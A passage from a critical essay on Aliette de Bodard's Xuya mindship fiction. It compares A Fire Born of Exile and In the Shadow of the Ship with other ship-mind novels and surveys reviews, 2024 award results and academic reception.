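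Gareth L. Powell's *Embers of War* (2018) comes closer to de Bodard. Its heroine, *Trouble Dog*, is a warship who takes part in a massacre, resigns her commission and joins a rescue service. Engineers grew part of her brain from human and canine cells, and she thinks of the other warships of her class as brothers and sisters. But the military made her for a job, and she can leave it when she can no longer bear it, whereas Heart's Sorrow is tied to the general as a son and cannot resign from that.

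Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* (2013) is about another ship who wants revenge. Its narrator, Breq, is the last surviving body of a troop carrier that once acted through a great many captive human bodies. She intends to kill the ruler of the empire, who destroyed the ship. JABberwocky's page for *A Fire Born of Exile* quotes The New York Times recommending the novel to readers of Leckie's trilogy. A commenter on Dear Author's review was also reminded of Leckie's book, and said she had felt the emotion in that version. Guts of Sea has much in common with Breq, but their legal positions differ. Leckie's ships belong to the empire, whose citizens call everyone "she" except ships and their captive bodies, which they call "it". Guts of Sea's empire wanted her dead but still recognised her as a person.

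De Bodard does not say how Xuya would regard a mind with no mother, so the rest of this paragraph is interpretation. One of Banks's Minds, arriving in the Belt, would be cleverer than anyone there but would have no lineage, no elders to speak for it and no agreed form of address. A copied mind would be worse off in one respect, because if there were two of Flowers, both would remember being head of the family and only one could be. An owned mind would presumably have an owner where Heart's Sorrow has parents, but the two relationships are more alike than they look. A commenter on Dear Author recalled that Anne McCaffrey's brainships spend years working off what a corporation charged them for their bodies and training, and filial piety is also a debt to the people who gave you your body and brought you up. Guts of Sea's case suggests that outsiders could gain kin by oath, since Quỳnh became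 her sister that way. But someone has to be willing to swear the oath, and the novel implies no protection for a mind whom nobody claims.

### Parents and their ships

Belonging to a family also exposes the ships to pressure from their relatives. In an interview with Locus, de Bodard said that fiction has three kinds of mother: the dead, the estranged, and the controlling and traumatic. Đức is plainly the controlling kind, and Heart's Sorrow's mothers also have fixed plans for him. A ship's size and long life do not protect it from a parent's expectations. The families are also unequal. Emily M. was surprised that a society so relaxed about same-sex marriage still has a "lesser spouse", whose duties include bearing or raising the children.

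Regina, on Goodreads, noticed that parents can choose whether to have a mindship child, and that de Bodard never says how the children feel about this or whether any of them would rather have had a human shape. De Bodard told Thornton that ships and humans have different ideas of embodiment and of the passage of time, but all three viewpoint characters in this novel are human. She had told *The Tea Master and the Detective* from the ship's point of view. Here, readers learn what Flowers thought about during her helpless years, or what Heart's Sorrow makes of his hull, only through other characters.

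This affects how we read Minh's decision to have a mindship of her own. A NetGalley reader was baffled that a girl who had just escaped an abusive mother would commit to motherhood before finding out who she was without her mother. Minh may want to show that she can do better than Đức, and she has good reason to think well of ships, since her best friend is one. But bearing a Mind is dangerous, and she is very young. She is also choosing the body in which someone else will live for centuries.

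## Reviews, awards and later Xuya fiction since 2023

Of the 379 people who had rated *A Fire Born of Exile* on Goodreads, 279 gave it four or five stars and only 15 gave it one or two. Many of the early reviewers had free advance copies, and some were already fans of the series, so the ratings are probably a little high. Publishers Weekly called the book a touching romance. The reviewer for Locus thought it even better than *The Red Scholar's Wake*, according to an extract on JABberwocky's page. Ian Sales agreed on his blog, It Doesn't Have To Be Right…. *Aliette de Bodard’s A FIRE BORN OF EXILE is Out Tomorrow!*, a post by de Bodard's British agents at Zeno Agency, quotes The New York Times on the book's "twisty political thrills".

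Jayne, a reviewer at the romance site Dear Author, gave it a D. Few people disliked it that much, but many who enjoyed it had some of the same complaints.

### Critics and readers

Jayne's main complaint was that she felt nothing. She wanted "blood-pumping emotion" from a revenge story, but the crimes Quỳnh is avenging happen before the novel opens, and the characters recall them briefly or calmly. She disliked nearly everyone in the book, and the exception, apparently Hoà, struck her as "a saintly drip".

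On StoryGraph, the reader emilyredwood, who normally loves this kind of plot, also felt distant from it and found no urgency in the first two-thirds. A *Nirvana in Fire* fan on Goodreads blamed the subdued style and the time Quỳnh spends feeling sorry for herself. Another fan of the drama, on NetGalley, noticed that all three viewpoint characters describe their feelings in great detail, but still felt detached from their pain and love. The setting kept distracting this reader just as a character was becoming interesting.

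A story that starts after the crime need not have this effect. *Nirvana in Fire* also starts there, but a long television series has more time to make viewers care about a dead army. De Bodard has about 400 pages, which must also hold three viewpoints and a love story. Her prose is dense, which some people enjoy. One NetGalley reader cared deeply about all the characters and was glad that the writing forced a slower pace.

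The density also affects how well people follow the setting. Jayne said the background gave her a headache. She compared the book to a tour of the *Titanic* in which the guide describes the cabins, clothes and food but never mentions icebergs or the shortage of lifeboats. But a Booklist reviewer, quoted by JABberwocky, thought the novel might be a perfect introduction to Xuya because it stands alone.

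Both can be right, because a newcomer needs no earlier plot to follow this one, but de Bodard doesn't stop to explain bots, overlays (the digital decoration that people add to rooms and clothes) or the rules of lineages. SF Encyclopedia goes further than Jayne and calls the novel "complexly intertwined with previous volumes". Readers gave conflicting advice. One on NetGalley recommended starting with *The Tea Master and the Detective* or *Seven of Infinities* to learn about mindships, while Annemieke, on Goodreads, considered this novel more approachable than *The Red Scholar's Wake*. Brok3n, also on Goodreads, posted a cast list to help others and reported that the confusion peaked in chapter three. Knowing the series doesn't seem to determine whether readers get lost. Jayne had read several of the books and still did, while Sofia, another Goodreads reader, began with this one and complained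 only that she wanted more.

Peter, on Goodreads, objected to the setting for a different reason. He disliked rigid hierarchies in which the only way to defeat a powerful official is to disgrace her before the throne, and part of him wanted to "tear down the palace and institute a fair system". He also had trouble keeping track of the characters and the plot. Jayne, by contrast, had singled out the social hierarchy as the part she loved. Peter does not apply his objection to the mindships, but their standing comes from the same order of lineages and elders that gives Đức her power. If a revolution abolished inherited rank, the ships would need some other claim to respect.

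The romance divided reviewers most sharply. Jayne called it "insta-love" and thought it existed to push the two women around the plot. A NetGalley reader could not see why Quỳnh would risk a plan that had taken her years for someone she had known for a few days, or perhaps a week. Kelsey, on Goodreads, considered the relationship the book's weak link. But Lynne M. Thomas, co-editor of *Uncanny Magazine*, which had published de Bodard's stories, called it "a glorious slow burn". (Her NetGalley review is unsigned, but JABberwocky quotes a sentence from it under her name.) They may disagree about the pace because Quỳnh and Hoà want each other at once, but Quỳnh takes most of the novel to believe that she deserves to be loved.

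Salon Futura's reviewer found the lovers' quarrel "entirely believable", since the plot offers so many chances for misunderstanding and betrayal. The reviewer is not fond of romance because the formula requires a falling-out in the middle, and writers make their characters behave strangely to produce one. That had been the reviewer's one reservation about *The Red Scholar's Wake*. A believable quarrel doesn't resolve Jayne's doubt that the women would have fallen in love in the first place. Denise Ruttan, on Goodreads, gave up on the book at first, partly because the courtship felt rushed. When she tried again in a different mood, she still thought it was instant love, but by then she loved the couple.

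Fewer reviewers criticized the ships. Sibil, who gave the novel three and a half stars on Goodreads, was fascinated by them and wished only that there had been more. Emily M. wanted a brief explanation of what they are. A NetGalley reader who called this the least enjoyable Xuya story so far did not want to meet its human characters again, but might read more about Heart's Sorrow and Guts of Sea. Salon Futura's reviewer hoped that de Bodard would say more in later books about how humans raise and educate ships.

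### Awards

Locus (2024) listed *A Fire Born of Exile* among the ten finalists for best science fiction novel in the Locus Awards, which readers decide in a ballot open to the public. Locus announced on 22 June that Martha Wells's *System Collapse* had won. Sales mistakenly wrote that de Bodard's novel made no award shortlists in 2024, and found this surprising.

The earlier novel had done better with award juries and voters. JABberwocky Literary Agency's *The Red Scholar's Wake by Aliette de Bodard* lists that book as a finalist for the Locus Award, the Arthur C. Clarke Award and the British Science Fiction Association Award.

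Glasgow 2024's *2024 Hugo Award Finalists* (2024), the official list from that year's World Science Fiction Convention, includes The Universe of Xuya under Best Series, a category for a body of connected work. NetGalley's British page for *A Fire Born of Exile* wrongly advertises the novel itself as a "2024 Hugo Award finalist". The novel no doubt helped the series, but voters were also considering more than fifteen years of stories. Xuya came fifth of six in the final vote, according to Locus' *Complete 2024 Hugo Voting* (2024). Ann Leckie's Imperial Radch books, which include *Ancillary Justice*, won.

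Both awards therefore went to fiction about artificial persons who start out as property, while de Bodard's ships are born as someone's child. The results are weak evidence of what voters thought of her idea, because Wells and Leckie are both very popular and people also vote for a novel or series because of its plot and jokes.

Hugo Club (2024), a blog about the awards, found it astonishing that de Bodard had never won a Hugo, fifteen years after she was shortlisted for the Astounding Award for new writers. Xuya may not get another chance at one soon, because the next book was only 96 pages long and, as a commenter on the blog pointed out, the series cannot be nominated again until it has grown by at least two works totalling 240,000 words.

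### *In the Shadow of the Ship*

Subterranean Press published Aliette de Bodard's novella *In the Shadow of the Ship* on 30 September 2024. Its mindship, *The Nightjar, Thirsting For Water*, carried part of her family out of a war and suffered serious damage in the escape. Her relatives still live inside her. De Bodard introduces Nightjar on her page for the book as "ship, matriarch, savior, killer", and explains that the ship demands the family's children as a Tribute to preserve herself.

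Khuyên, the heroine, grew up on board the ship. According to Broken Engines' *In the Shadow of the Ship* (2024), her cousin Anh once invited her into the ship's dead zones, and she refused. At sixteen she ran away. She joined the civil service and became a magistrate on planets that the war had ruined. Four years later she returns for her grandmother's funeral, and Anh begs her for help and then vanishes. Khuyên searches for her with Thảo, a stranger who knows more about the ship than she should.

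The reviewers describe the Tribute slightly differently. Bourke writes that the children are "sent" into the dead zones, which makes the adults responsible, while Broken Engines writes that Nightjar lures them. Both are probably true, since Nightjar cannot speak and needs relatives who will guess what she wants and keep quiet about it. Bourke places much of the blame on elders who should have protected the young. According to Dear Author's *In the Shadow of the Ship by Aliette de Bodard*, the family treats Khuyên as a disgrace because she left before it could call on her as Tribute.

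The family's reasoning is a monstrous version of filial piety. The children owe Nightjar their lives twice over, since she is their ancestor and she also saved the family from the war. A tale in the *Twenty-Four Filial Exemplars*, an old Chinese collection also popular in Vietnam, has similar logic. A poor man named Guo Ju cannot feed both his mother and his small son, so he decides to bury the boy alive, because he can have another child but not another mother. While digging the grave he finds a pot of gold, and the boy lives. The tale presents him as a model son. De Bodard tells a story of this kind from the point of view of a child who got away, and no such discovery has spared the children on Nightjar.

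Unlike Flowers' relatives in the Belt, Nightjar's relatives also have a practical reason to obey, because their matriarch is the ship they live on. If Khuyên, as a magistrate, had another authority arrest or destroy the ship, everyone aboard would lose both their home and the elder who rescued them.

Bourke compares Khuyên with one of the heroines of *A Fire Born of Exile*, evidently Minh, because each has a mother who neither loves nor accepts her. Minh is luckier because Flowers can overrule her mother, whereas in the novella the parents and the ship are on the same side and Khuyên has no elder to appeal to. De Bodard adds that a critical voice in Khuyên's head sounds very much like Nightjar's. This makes the ship more like a human parent than her size or her dead zones would suggest, since many people still hear a parent's criticism years after leaving home.

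Critics liked the novella. Bourke praised its emotional complexity, and Reading Reality's *A- #BookReview* (2024) gave it an A-. Even Jayne at Dear Author gave it a B-. She found it weird and creepy, and thought it worked better than most of the longer Xuya books because it had less room for bots, topknots and the taste of tea. She could have done without the romance, which she called very slight. Readers who had asked for more about mindships now had a whole book about living inside one, but the ship cannot explain herself, so they still had to judge her without her perspective.

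This is the last Xuya book listed in SF Encyclopedia's entry, which was updated in October 2025. The entry lists *Navigational Entanglements* (2024) separately from the series, though that book also has spaceflight and an empire. Hugo Club describes it as a political thriller about a neurodivergent navigator who hunts a dangerous creature after an imperial envoy is assassinated.

### Scholarship and the debate about AI

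Academic work on Xuya concerns the earlier fiction. The fullest example is Eleanor Drage's *The Planetary Humanism of European Women's Science Fiction*, an open-access book that discusses three Xuya works alongside fiction from Britain, Italy and Spain. Drage argues that European women have long used utopian science fiction to question who counts as human, especially in relation to race and gender. She takes the term "planetary humanism" from the British scholar Paul Gilroy, who hoped for a humanism that no longer sorted people by race.

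Xuya fits this argument only in part. De Bodard writes mainly about people whom older space fiction treated as aliens, and she counts their ships as persons too, but her empires still rank everybody by age, office and birth. Peter's wish to tear down the palace is arguably closer to Gilroy's hope than anything the characters of *A Fire Born of Exile* attempt.

Drage also studies the ethics of AI at the University of Cambridge, so at least one specialist in that field has taken the series seriously. No one has documented any influence of *A Fire Born of Exile* itself on the debate about AI. Its reviewers wrote about revenge, romance and difficult mothers, and some may not have thought of the ships as AI. When a commenter at Dear Author brought up Leckie's ship, Jayne asked whether it was an AI and explained that in the Xuya books the spaceship contains a human mind.
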